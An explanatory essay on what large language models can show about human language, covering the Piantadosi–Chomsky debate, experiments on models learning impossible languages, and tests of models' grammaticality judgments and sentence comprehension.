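To count the success of language models as evidence, we have to specify what it is evidence for. Piantadosi makes the claim more specific by comparing models. Earlier neural networks predicted text less well than those with an attention mechanism, which lets the prediction of a word depend on particular words far back in the text. Researchers can also alter one part of a network and see which abilities get worse. These comparisons offer more than Chomsky's videotapes do because they test specific ideas about what a system needs to produce language.

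Successful language models show what a machine needs to produce fluent language, but people may do it differently, just as two pupils can both answer 56 by different methods. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) make a similar point in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, where they argue that the fact that aeroplanes burn jet fuel is no reason to conclude that birds do.

Two other critics of Piantadosi, Jon Rawski and Baumont, accused him of a logical fallacy for inferring a similar mechanism from similar behaviour. Swimming makes people wet, but a wet person may have had a shower instead. Piantadosi agrees that his argument is not a proof, but says that few scientific arguments are. Scientists believe the laws of thermodynamics partly because those laws predict what happens in a steam engine.

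Piantadosi is right about the logic, but how strongly wet hair suggests a swim depends on whether we already had reason to suspect one. Kodner and colleagues argue that human-like output supports a model of the mind only when there are other reasons to find the model plausible, and they see several reasons to doubt that language models are plausible. A child hears at most about ten million words or word-pieces a year. At that rate, it would take 30,000 years to hear the 300 billion used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Children also make characteristic mistakes. They often say "feeled" for "felt", but they hardly ever invent irregular forms, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing". Kodner and colleagues report that neural networks still failed to reproduce this pattern, even when their overall accuracy was high.

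Piantadosi responds to the point about data by suggesting that the models may need most of the text to learn about the world and much less to learn grammar. If so, the 30,000-year figure exaggerates the difference. But both the criticism and this reply rely on evidence about how the models learn, which fluent output alone can't provide.

### Is a trained model a theory?

The boldest of the three claims is that a language model doesn't need a theory to go with it, because training has already produced one. Piantadosi explains this with a physicist who doesn't know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to distance squared. Leaving out the constants, the physicist can write both possibilities into a single formula:

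F = α × (1/r) + (1 − α) × (1/r²)

Here F is the force, r is the distance, and α is a number the physicist finds by experiment. If doubling the distance from 1 to 2 cuts the force to a half, then α is 1 and the force is inversely proportional to distance. If the force falls to a quarter, then α is 0 and the force is inversely proportional to distance squared. The physicist has chosen between two theories just by fitting a number. On Piantadosi's view, training a language model also chooses among theories this way, but with billions of numbers and a vast range of possible theories.

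The comparison holds in part, because a trained model makes definite predictions that can turn out wrong, which some informal theories do not. But the physicist knew in advance which law each value of α stood for, and nobody has that knowledge about the numbers in a language model. Piantadosi thinks "the theory is certainly in there", but concedes that finding out what the numbers mean can take a lot of further work.

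Norvig uses an example to show what is missing. When the US Supreme Court justices meet, each shakes hands once with every other. The number of handshakes among n justices is n × (n − 1)/2, but a table could also list the answers for zero to nine justices. Both give the same predictions for the present court. If Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45, but the table would have no answer. A language model extends to new cases as the formula does, but, as with the table, a person can't see why its numbers are right by reading them.

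Katzir (2023), in *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, jokes that with about a hundred billion numbers to interpret, "one might simply use a living child as a model". A child is a perfect model of how children learn language and predicts their behaviour better than any computer, but nobody would call a child a theory of language.

Piantadosi thinks his critics are asking for a kind of explanation that science doesn't always provide. There is probably no simple theory of IBM's share price, and physicists use quantum mechanics although they can't picture it. The share price is the better example, because language might be just as complicated. Quantum mechanics is different because physicists can write down its equations and work out what follows from each assumption. Hardly anyone could do that with a language model, even if its builders published every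 number in it.

Piantadosi is more convincing when he says that Chomsky's own explanations don't go very far. Chomsky traces much of grammar to an operation called "merge", which joins two elements into one, and he and Robert Berwick call it the simplest operation of its kind. Piantadosi objects that they don't compare it with other simple operations that could also build complex structures. But this shows only that Chomsky's theory may be poor, which doesn't make a language model an explanation.

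Katzir also argues that the models are the wrong kind of theory for people, because they don't separate what is likely from what is grammatical. In April 2023 he gave GPT-4 the words "The little duck that met the horses with the blue spots yesterday" and asked whether "are" or "destroys" was the better next word. It chose "are", which is more common but ungrammatical here, because the subject is one duck. Katzir accepted that later models might get such examples right, but said they would still lack the distinction. But "Snails died the old" shows only that raw probability mixes grammar with the frequency of words. Futrell and Mahowald point out that several things also influence people's judgements of sentences, and that linguists use controlled comparisons to separate them. Researchers can use the same kind of comparison with a model.

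The other distinction Katzir finds missing in language models is between competence and performance. People struggle with "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", but often work it out with more time, which suggests that they knew the rule all along. Katzir found that extra time did not help GPT-3.5 with a similar sentence, and concluded that its knowledge was at fault. That conclusion is now harder to defend as a claim about language models in general, because many newer chatbots work through a problem in writing before they answer, and often do better the longer they work.

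### The essay in *The New York Times*

In March 2023, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull applied the complaint about explanation to chatbots. *Iconic leftist intellectual Noam Chomsky says chatbots are 'marvels of machine learning'* (Bove, 2023) quotes their essay at length. They write that saying what is, was or will be the case is only "description and prediction", and that explanation also requires saying what is not the case and "what could and could not be the case". They call explanation "the mark of true intelligence" and say that chatbots lack it.

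Someone who has noticed that a barometer's needle falls before a storm can predict storms without being able to explain the connection. If they could explain it, they would also know that pushing the needle down with a finger will not make it rain. They may never learn this from observation alone, however many barometers they watch, if nobody has ever touched a needle.

But Chomsky's complaint at MIT in 2011 was about scientific understanding, since he said that researchers had built models without explaining language. In the 2023 essay, he and his co-authors made a claim about machine understanding when they said that the program itself could not explain things.

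The claim about the programs was also doubtful when the essay appeared. Piantadosi notes that models of the time correctly handled several of the essay's examples, including reasoning about what would happen in imaginary situations and the sentence about John being "too stubborn to talk to". This does not affect the 2011 complaint, because a chatbot's correct answer doesn't show how the chatbot reached it.

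### Norm and Claudette

Futrell and Mahowald look for a position between Chomsky's and Piantadosi's. They imagine a linguist, Norm, and an engineer, Claudette, who agree in 1968 that his theories ought to help her build a machine that talks. By 2025 she has her machine, but its design seems to use none of his theories. Futrell and Mahowald think it would be a mistake for Norm to say that the machine is no more relevant to linguistics than submarine engineering is to the study of fish, or for Claudette to say that his theories have turned out to be useless.

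Claudette would discard decades of discoveries about how sentences work, and with them most of the questions people would want to ask about her machine. Without Norm, she might not think to test whether the machine treats "How many cars did they ask if the mechanics fixed?" differently from "How many mechanics did they ask if fixed the cars?" As recently as 2015, a group of linguists claimed that statistical methods could not distinguish the two sentences without some built-in grammatical structure.

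That claim is also the reason Norm can't ignore the machine. Futrell and Mahowald describe language models as working proofs of concept: they can show that something is possible even if people do it another way. An ichthyologist can't learn from a submarine how a fish uses its tail, but if her colleagues claimed that nothing can move under water without a tail, a single submarine would prove them wrong. A language model can likewise prove a linguist wrong who says that no system could learn a certain rule from text alone, as long as the model has learned the rule and not a shortcut that happens to give the right answers.

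This is a much smaller claim than Piantadosi's, and it doesn't require anyone to understand how the model works. It also doesn't answer Chomsky's main objection. In an interview about his critics (Mirfakhraie 2023, *ChatGPT and human intelligence*), he says that language models cannot even in principle shed light on how people acquire language, because they do just as well with impossible languages. He compares them to a physicist whose theory lists things that happen and things that can't, without distinguishing between them. If he is right about what the models can learn, a model that has mastered English still can't explain why children learn languages like English and not the impossible ones.

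## Do language models learn impossible languages as easily as human ones?

Some impossible languages are much harder for language models to learn than English, but others are almost as easy, and occasionally easier. Chomsky's claim that the models learn impossible and human languages equally well is central to his case against them. In Mirfakhraie's interview, he calls this the "major flaw" and the enormous amount of text they need the "minor flaw".

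Chomsky wants to know why human languages have the rules they have. If a model could learn any language at all, he could learn very little about this from its success with English. A model that could learn only human languages would be more informative.

Chomsky holds that children are born with a "universal grammar" that makes some languages easy for them to learn. His theory also predicts that other languages are impossible for them. The linguist Tim Hunter told Quanta Magazine (2025) that it makes little sense to say people are hardwired to learn certain things unless they are also hardwired not to learn others.

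In their *New York Times* essay, Chomsky and his co-authors wrote that chatbots learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Bowers and Mitchell (2025) quote and defend this passage in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. To test the claim, researchers can train one copy of a model on English and another on the same sentences altered by an impossible rule. They then measure how well each copy predicts new sentences in its own language, and how much training it needs. Because the claim is about ease, a model that masters both languages but needs much more training for the impossible one is evidence against the claim.

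### A rule that counts to three

Suppose a language makes a sentence negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is.

| Sentence | English | "Not" after the third word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The baby will sleep | The baby will not sleep | The baby will not sleep |
| The baby in the pram will sleep | The baby in the pram will not sleep | The baby in not the pram will sleep |
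| The man who will drive is tired | The man who will drive is not tired | The man who not will drive is tired |

The two rules give the same result for the first sentence, so a child who heard only sentences like that could not tell which rule the adults were using. In the last sentence, an English speaker has to treat "the man who will drive" as a single unit, which linguists call a constituent, ignore the "will" inside it, and put "not" after "is". The counting rule is easier to state and to program, yet no known language has a rule like it.

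### What people do with impossible rules

The best-known human evidence comes from a 2003 brain-imaging study by Mariacristina Musso, Andrea Moro and their colleagues. They taught German speakers some real rules of Italian or Japanese, and some invented rules that depended on the positions of words. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in language, increased as people learned the real rules, but did not increase in the same way for the invented ones. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025), a commentary by critics of language models, describes this result as selective inhibition of a network that includes Broca's area.

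But the German speakers did learn the invented rules. The study suggests that adults learn them differently, perhaps as they would solve a puzzle. Chomsky allows for this when he tells Mirfakhraie that people cannot acquire impossible languages "in the manner of children (if at all)".

The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli tried to separate language learning from puzzle-solving by working with Christopher, a man who could not live independently but knew more than 15 languages. They taught him an invented language called Epun. One of its rules marked emphasis by adding an ending to the third word of the sentence. Christopher learned real languages easily, but he never worked out this rule. Students who were also taught Epun didn't work it out either, although they learned some other unnatural rules that he could not. Smith and Tsimpli attributed this difference to the students'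 ability to use general reasoning, which Christopher found difficult.

This evidence fits Chomsky's theory, but it comes from adults, one of them very unusual, and it would be unethical to raise a child in an impossible language as a test. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) accept that no natural language has counting rules, but point out that linguists "still lack a solid theory of what is impossible in human grammar". Researchers who test models therefore have to choose examples that everyone will accept as impossible.

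### Kallini and colleagues' altered Englishes

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) created a range of impossible languages from about 100 million words of English, roughly what a child might encounter. Some shuffle the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order that depends on the sentence's length. Milder versions shuffle only within groups of three, five or ten words, or put every other word first and the rest after. Others reverse all or part of the sentence.

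The languages closest to Chomsky's concern have rules based on counting words. Kallini and colleagues removed the ending from verbs such as "cleans" and put a separate marker, S for singular or P for plural, four words later. "He cleans his very messy bookshelf" became "He clean his very messy bookshelf S". For comparison, they made a version with the marker directly after the verb, "He clean S his very messy bookshelf".

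They trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on each language, five times over, and measured its "perplexity" on 10,000 new sentences. Perplexity depends on how surprising each word is to the model:

surprisal of a word = −log₂ P(word | the words before it)

perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

If a model gives each actual next word a probability of 1/8, its average surprisal is 3 bits and its perplexity is 8. This is the same uncertainty as in a choice among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

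Unaltered English had the lowest perplexity of the shuffled group throughout training. Random shuffles had the highest, followed by fixed shuffles of whole sentences. Languages were easier to learn when the rule shuffled words in smaller groups. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-2 model on a smaller sample of the same text and reported a perplexity of 23.2 for English, 36.8 for a fixed shuffle and 42.7 for a random one.

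Reversed English was much closer to ordinary English, and the counting languages barely differed from their control. Kallini and colleagues therefore looked at the markers alone. The model predicted a marker best when it came directly after the verb, and gave a missing marker the lowest probability in that position. It also learned to predict a marker placed four words later, but less well.

"Mission: Impossible Language Models" concluded that GPT-2 "struggles to learn impossible languages", which challenged Chomsky's claim that language models learn possible and impossible languages with "equal facility". The result refutes that claim if it is meant to cover every impossible language, but how much it shows about human grammar depends on why the model struggled.

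### Are the hard languages hard for the right reason?

Bowers and Mitchell object that the random shuffle has no word order to learn. This objection is fair, and it applies to the measure as well as the language. Ten different words can appear in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, so even a perfect learner would predict randomly shuffled sentences less well than English ones. Its higher perplexity would result from the randomness of the text and would not be evidence of the learner's preferences.

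The fixed shuffle avoids this problem. Each English sentence s has exactly one shuffled counterpart s′, and anyone who knows the rule can recover s from s′. The two sentences therefore have the same probability, P(s′) = P(s), and a perfect learner would have the same perplexity in both languages. GPT-2 had higher perplexity in the shuffled language, so that language must have been harder for it to learn. Bowers and Mitchell reply that the rule uses one arbitrary order for five-word sentences, another for six-word sentences and so on, so learning it amounts to learning many random languages at once. That would probably be harder for any learner, with or without a universal grammar.

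They consider GPT-2's success with some impossible languages more important than its failures with others. Every learning method must do badly with something, so they are unimpressed that GPT-2 did badly with shuffled English. But they think a model of human learning should not learn partly reversed English almost as easily as English.

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, raises a more precise objection to the counting experiment. The impossible language has a marker four words from the verb, while the control has one right next to it. A model could learn the control more easily just because its marker is nearer, even if it learns structure-based rules no more easily than counting rules. Both languages also keep all the other structure-based rules of English, such as the rule that a verb agrees with "gifts" and not "man"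 in "the gifts from the man".

Human languages let related words be far apart, as long as structure determines where they go. Hunter therefore suggests comparing the counting language with one that puts the marker after the verb's object, however long the object is. In "He clean it with a big red broom", the structural rule gives "He clean it S with a big red broom", and the counting rule gives "He clean it with a big S red broom". In "He clean the bookshelf that is messy", the structural rule puts the marker at the end, further from the verb than the counting rule does. If a model still learned the structural rule more easily, the marker's nearness to the verb could not be the whole explanation.

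Hunter admits that building such a language would mean settling some awkward cases, such as what counts as the object in "look up the number". But Chomsky's argument requires this comparison, and Kallini and colleagues did not make it.

### Twelve languages, then nine

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, tested whether the preference that Kallini and colleagues found in English extends to other languages. They trained small GPT-2 models on translations of the same material into 12 languages. For 11 of them, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every shuffled or reversed version at each point they checked. The exception was Italian, where the version with neighbouring words swapped had slightly lower perplexity than the real one, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

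The model did less well at separating all the real languages from all the impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic each had a higher perplexity than English shuffled in groups of three. Yang and colleagues used the perplexities to sort real languages from impossible ones automatically, and the sorting scored 0.75, where 1 would be perfect.

They also rearranged noun phrases in orders that no known language uses, such as "books three the fantastically interesting". Perplexity did not show a preference for real orders, perhaps because imposing any strict order makes text more predictable. But in a separate test of whether models preferred the order they had been trained on, models trained on natural text did better than those trained on the two orders found in no known language.

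Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 did not generally learn real languages more easily than altered ones. They trained it on Wikipedia text in nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian, and compared each language with six altered versions. The real language was easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, close to the 27 expected by chance. It was easier in 8 of 9 comparisons with a version that swapped neighbouring words, but in only 2 of 9 with a fully reversed version, and 2 of 9 with one that swapped the first and third words.

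This is evidence against the view that every impossible language would be harder for the model to learn, but the count of 28 makes the evidence look more even than it is. Swapping two words at the start of a long sentence leaves most of the text unchanged, so very small differences decide those comparisons. The count gives each of them the same weight as a large difference. Kallini and colleagues had already found that average perplexity can hide a difference at the words a rule affects.

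Ziv and colleagues also divided text into words differently and changed some details of training, which they acknowledge might have affected the results. They argue that a real explanation of human languages should not depend on such choices. That seems right, because a preference for human languages that appears only under some training settings can hardly explain why every human community has ended up with such a language.

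### Slower learning, or worse learning?

In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2026) changed the word order of English and Japanese in ways that are unlikely but not impossible in human languages. The models reached similar perplexities on the original and altered versions but learned the altered ones more slowly. Xu and colleagues warned that errors in the altered text may explain part of this difference.

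McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026), in *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, avoided such errors by inventing languages with only six symbols and no meanings. Each language mixed several patterns, which came one after another in the easy version and alternated in the hard one. For example, "aab" and "ccd" would become "aabccd" in the easy version and "acacbd" in the hard one. To predict a symbol in the hard version, a model had to ignore the symbols just before it and look further back.

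GPT-2 came within 1% of the best possible score on every language, but it learned the alternating versions more slowly, and the delay generally grew with the distance. DeBERTa, which learns by filling in gaps using the text on both sides, showed no such delay. McInnerney and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's difficulty may come from having to predict text in order. People might share this difficulty for a similar reason, since they also hear sentences one word at a time. However, GPT-2 and DeBERTa differ in other ways that could also explain the delay.

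In another experiment, the results depended on the model's design. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 had an average prediction error of 0.83 on English, 1.63 on a version with a counting rule for negation and 1.81 on reversed English. An older type of network, the LSTM, showed much smaller differences. But each result comes from a single training run. The figure for reversed English conflicts with the small or absent differences that other researchers found, so it would be unwise to rely on it. In *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026), every model found English easier than shuffled English, but another kind of impossible language was easier than English.

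### Bigger models

All these experiments used small models, while Chomsky was talking about ChatGPT. Jia and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion internal numbers, over a hundred times as many as small GPT-2. The percentages show how much higher the perplexity was than for the matching version of ordinary English:

| Change to English | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
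| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Every other word first | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Part of sentence reversed | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The differences are much smaller in the larger models, except with the random shuffle, which is impossible to learn fully. Llama did very slightly better with fully reversed English than with its control. Jia and colleagues conclude that large models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, and that their results are closer to Chomsky's view than to Kallini's.

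However, Jia and colleagues started with models that already knew English. Llama and Qwen had been trained on trillions of words and word-pieces before their further training on the altered text, so they only had to learn how the English had been rearranged. Their position is closer to that of the German adults in the brain scanner than to that of a baby. Their earlier training may also have included many of the books and film subtitles used in the test, which would help explain Qwen's remarkably low perplexity of about 2.5 on ordinary English.

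The effect of size is also less clear than it looks in the table, because the three models differ in other ways too. Among the Qwen models, the gap for the fixed shuffle stayed at about 22% from half a billion to 7 billion parameters, and fell to 17% only in the largest model. To find out whether large models share a child's difficulties, researchers would have to train them from scratch on impossible languages, which would be very expensive.

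### What would a preference explain?

The most consistent finding is that models learn more easily when words that help to predict each other are close together, a property Kallini and colleagues call information locality. This explains why models struggle with fully shuffled sentences but have little trouble with reversed ones, in which words keep the same neighbours. If people's memory also favours nearby words, a limit on memory may partly explain why no one speaks shuffled English, and that part of the explanation would not require a special grammar.

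Locality cannot explain the absence of the third-word rule, though. English speakers readily put "is" after the whole phrase "the man who will drive", and a rule based on structure can separate words by more than a counting rule does. These experiments therefore provide the least evidence for Chomsky's strongest example, and they will not provide more until someone makes a comparison like Hunter's.

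In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025), Kallini and Christopher Potts propose changing the design of models step by step until they distinguish possible languages from impossible ones better. This could show researchers which changes help. But if they keep adjusting a model until it does badly on a particular list of impossible languages, that result will prove little. They would need to test the model on languages not used in the adjustments and check its predictions against human learners.

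If models turn out to have no preference for possible languages over impossible ones, Bowers and Mitchell would conclude that they are inadequate as models of human learning. That would be correct if the models were meant as a complete account of how children learn. But in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), Futrell and Mahowald reply to their critics that a model can be informative even if it can also learn impossible languages. Their earlier point about proofs of concept supports them, because it holds even if a model could have learned the opposite rule just as well. So Chomsky's argument would show that a language model doesn't explain why human languages are as they are, but he goes too far when he says that we can't learn anything about language acquisition from models.

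### A preference is not understanding

None of these results would settle whether a model understands English. Someone who learned to put "not" after the third word, as the German speakers may have done, would still understand English as well as before. A Martian who could learn every conceivable language might understand all of them. If models learn possible and impossible languages equally well, they are unlike children, but they may still understand the languages they have learned.

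A preference for human languages would not show understanding either. A program that only counts which word follows which could learn to put a marker directly after a verb, but it would do very badly at putting one four words later, because it uses only the previous word to predict the next. It would also predict most shuffled sentences less accurately than English ones. By the measures in these experiments, this program would have a stronger preference for human-like languages than GPT-2 does, but nobody thinks it understands language.

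## Do harder questions about sentences reveal what fluent output hides?

Harder questions have exposed many mistakes that fluent text does not show. But the best-known ones come from models that are now old, and some resulted from how researchers asked the questions. The judge in an imitation game only has to say which participant seems human, and can spend the whole game on small talk. A linguist can instead pick a sentence on which a program that has learned a rule would answer differently from one that has learned a shortcut.

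### One word apart

The simplest tool for this is the minimal pair, two nearly identical sentences of which only one is acceptable. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" is fine, but "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is not. Researchers feed the model both sentences and compare the probability it gives to each, without having to ask it a question.

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%. Both sentences begin with the same five words, which contribute equally to each probability, so the comparison depends on "are" or "is" and the words that follow.

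Because the two sentences use almost the same words, this avoids the problem with "Snails died the old", which GPT-2 rated above a grammatical sentence made of rarer words. The choice of pair still matters. After "the keys to the cabinet", a program that looked only at the previous word would choose "is" to match "cabinet", and fail. A program that always favoured "are" would pass, but researchers can catch it with "the key to the cabinets", where the right verb is "is".

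Pairs can also test whether a model can tell plausible sentences from implausible ones. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". A model that gives the first sentence a higher probability has learned something about archers, though perhaps only that "archer" and "arrow" often appear together.

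### Asking for a verdict

Researchers can also ask the model directly whether a sentence is acceptable, as linguists do with people. In 2023 Dentella, Günther and Leivada tested several OpenAI models this way on 80 English sentences. They concluded that the models tended to say yes to everything and could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that a model needs to know both English grammar and what people mean by "grammatically correct" to answer the question. A four-year-old who always says "the keys are" might have no idea how to answer. Hu and colleagues wrote a second version of each of the 80 sentences, changing only the feature under test, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two versions. On this test, the models scored at or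 near 100% on every type of sentence except centre-embedding, where one clause sits in the middle of another. People had scored only 47.1% on those sentences.

The probabilities also followed people's judgments of individual sentences. The more improbable a sentence was under the model, compared with its partner, the less often people had accepted it. The correlation was −0.74 for one model and −0.67 for another, so the probabilities accounted for roughly half of the variation in acceptance between sentences.

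A minimal pair is an easier test than the one people took, though, because the model has to rank two sentences, while people had to accept or reject one sentence on its own. So Hu and colleagues also gave four models the exact question people had seen, with the same two permitted answers. The bias towards yes disappeared in all but the oldest model. Two GPT-3.5 models from 2022 still did little better than chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

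That result is impressive, but scoring "higher than people" means matching the linguists' answer key more often. The key marks "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, yet 43% of the participants accepted it. A model that rejects it may agree with linguists more than with ordinary speakers. Hu and colleagues similarly argue against the original study that when people depart from the key, it is often because speakers really differ, not because their attention lapsed.

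Later work also found that models could give sensible verdicts. Johnsen (2025), in *Revisiting Generative Grammar with LLMs*, asked models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to rate two constructions that linguists have long used as evidence of hidden structure. One was the yes-or-no question, where turning "The man who will drive is tired" into a question requires a speaker to move "is", not "will". The other was the parasitic gap, as in "Which letters did you burn without opening?" English speakers accept this sentence even though nothing follows "opening", because "which letters" is the object of both verbs. By contrast, "You burned the letters without opening" sounds unfinished. The models reliably distinguished good versions of both constructions from bad ones.

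### Does the model know more than it can say?

Hu and Levy tested how much a model's answers to questions can hide by comparing them with the probabilities the model gives to words. In one experiment, they measured the probability that six models gave to "wings" after "A butterfly is a flying insect with four large", first with the sentence alone and then with a request in front, such as "What word is most likely to come next in the following sentence?" A model that handled the request perfectly would give the same probability both times, but the models often didn't. Across all the experiments, asking nearly always gave worse or no better results than reading the probabilities directly. The further the task was from plain next-word prediction, the less the answers agreed with the probabilities.

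They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to questions as its performance. On this view, a wrong answer does not prove that the model lacks the rule. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), a review of the field, agrees that the original findings about the 80 sentences need strong qualification. Katzir argues instead that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence.

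Hu and Levy are right about what a failed question can prove, but their distinction could lead us to excuse too many wrong answers. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice gets its answers and never sees the probabilities. If a model gives the right sentence a higher probability but can't use that information to answer a question about the sentence, it has some knowledge of English, though less than we would expect from a person who understands the sentence.

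Researchers can't always look up the probabilities a model assigns to words. With a closed chatbot, outsiders may only be able to ask it questions. Two days before the conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper, OpenAI stopped letting users look up the probabilities of arbitrary words in one of its models.

### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, published in March 2023, Chomsky and his two co-authors suggested that programs like ChatGPT "may well" misread "John is too stubborn to talk to". The sentence means that John is too stubborn for others to talk to him. A program might instead take it to mean that John is so stubborn that he won't talk to someone or other, since he does the talking in "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill". It might reach this reading by analogy with "John ate an apple", which can be shortened to "John ate", meaning that he ate something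 or other.

The essay predicts the mistake on the grounds that the programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax. This is an odd reason, since most English speakers can't explain those rules either, yet they read the sentence correctly.

People tried the sentence on ChatGPT the day the essay appeared. In a MetaFilter discussion, *Contemporary AIs "differ profoundly from how humans reason"* (2023), a user called justkevin reported that ChatGPT explained it as meaning that John won't listen to others and is hard or impossible to communicate with. This reading is correct, which counts against the essay's prediction.

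But this answer is weak evidence that ChatGPT had the rule. Stubborn people are hard to talk to, so a program could produce much the same answer from the words "stubborn" and "talk" in any order. Linguists had also been publishing the sentence with its correct interpretation for decades, and some of those explanations may have been in ChatGPT's training data. Later models may have been trained on the essay too.

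A better test would use a new sentence in which the usual associations suggest the wrong reading. In "The surgeon is too weak to operate on", the surgeon would be the patient, but in "The surgeon is too weak to operate on Bill", the surgeon would be the one operating. A program that relied on what surgeons usually do would choose the second reading for both sentences. If a program got both right, along with fifty more pairs like them, its success would be hard to explain unless it had something that worked like the rule.

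### Was Molly kissed?

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023, since revised), Dentella, Günther and colleagues asked about the meaning of sentences rather than whether they were grammatical. They wrote 40 questions with common verbs, personal names and no negatives. One question is whether Molly was kissed, given the text "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly". Another is whether Mary deceived Lucy, given "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary".

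Seven models answered every question three times with no limit on length, and three times with an instruction to use one word. That made 240 answers from each model, or 1,680 in all. Four hundred people each answered 20 of the questions three times, which adds another 24,000. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 26,680, but these numbers add up to 25,680.)

The people did far better than the models. In the paper's main comparison, a typical person answering a typical question had log-odds of 3.27 of being correct, which is a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−3.27)), or about 96%. The typical model was correct about 44% of the time when it could write freely and 69% when it had to answer in one word. Part of that improvement came from the scoring, because the researchers ignored anything a model wrote after its first relevant word.

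The models' answers also varied when a question was repeated. Google's Bard gave the same answer all three times on only 66% of items, and Falcon, the most consistent model, did so on 83%. Some variation is expected because chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, but a person who understood the sentence would not change their answer about whether Mary deceived Lucy.

One mistake is particularly hard to excuse. Google's Gemini was given the text "Franck read to himself and John read to himself, Anthony and Franck" and asked whether anyone had read to Franck. It replied at length that this was impossible to say, partly because there was no information about what John was reading. The reply was fluent, and a reader who hadn't seen the question might well have found it thoughtful.

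Some of the other questions are less clear-cut than they look. The expected answer about Molly is "no", but the text doesn't say that nobody kissed her. People answer "no" because they assume the writer would have mentioned it. A model that replies "the text doesn't say" has understood the sentence and is being pedantic. The expected answer was "no" for half of the 40 questions. The researchers gave credit to long answers with no clear error, so it is hard to tell how much this ambiguity affected the scores.

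The headline finding, that models perform at chance, is an average over seven very different systems. ChatGPT-4 answered 83% correctly, while Bard did worse than chance. Dentella and colleagues reply that even the best model did worse than the best people, since 51 of the 400 participants made no mistakes. But picking the top 51 of 400 people is a much more generous selection than picking the top model of seven. ChatGPT-4 fell well short of the typical person, and saying so would have been enough.

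The researchers ran these tests in December 2023, and in February 2024 for Gemini. Several generations of models have come out since, so the 44% may not describe the chatbots of 2026. Even within these studies, scores changed quickly from one model to the next. On the 80 sentences, OpenAI's models went from near chance in 2022 to better than people with GPT-4.

### Glarts and Escher sentences

Some of the same researchers later tested OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a model from early 2025 built to reason before it answers. In *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025) gave it 26 prompts, then ran them three more times with similar results. The model handled the first few prompts well, including questions about whom a pronoun referred to.

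It also correctly accepted "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs". To dog someone is to follow them, so the sentence means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. It has the same structure as "Fish fishermen catch eat worms". Murphy and colleagues then invented the word "glart", which could mean a kind of alien or the act of pleasing, and asked about "Glarts glarts glart glart glarts glarts". The model accepted this sentence, which has one noun too many. It also accepted a version with three extra nouns, and drew a tree diagram containing words that weren't in the sentence.

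The model also mistook what linguists call Escher sentences, after the artist who drew impossible staircases, for meaningful ones. "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have" sounds fine until one tries to say what it means. "Fewer athletes" needs a second number for comparison, as in "fewer than have been to Paris", and "I have" doesn't supply one. The model detected only that the sentence had an acceptable form.

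Its strangest failure was on a task that should be easy, writing an unmistakably ungrammatical sentence. A person could do this by listing words at random, whereas it wrote one that was surreal but grammatical.

People also make some of the mistakes that look bad for the model in these results. Escher sentences are famous because people accept them at first. Another prompt was "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which has three subjects but only two verbs. Dentella and colleagues say the missing verb in a nearly identical sentence may go unnoticed. When people miss it, linguists attribute the error to performance, since people can usually find the problem with more time. It would be unfair to count the same error in a model as proof that it has no grammar.

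The excuse is weaker for o3-mini-high than it was for GPT-3, because o3-mini-high had time to reason and Murphy and colleagues used its highest reasoning setting. If more time doesn't help, the model is more likely to be missing something. But they acknowledge that they had no human scores, so we don't know how many people would have done better on the same prompts.

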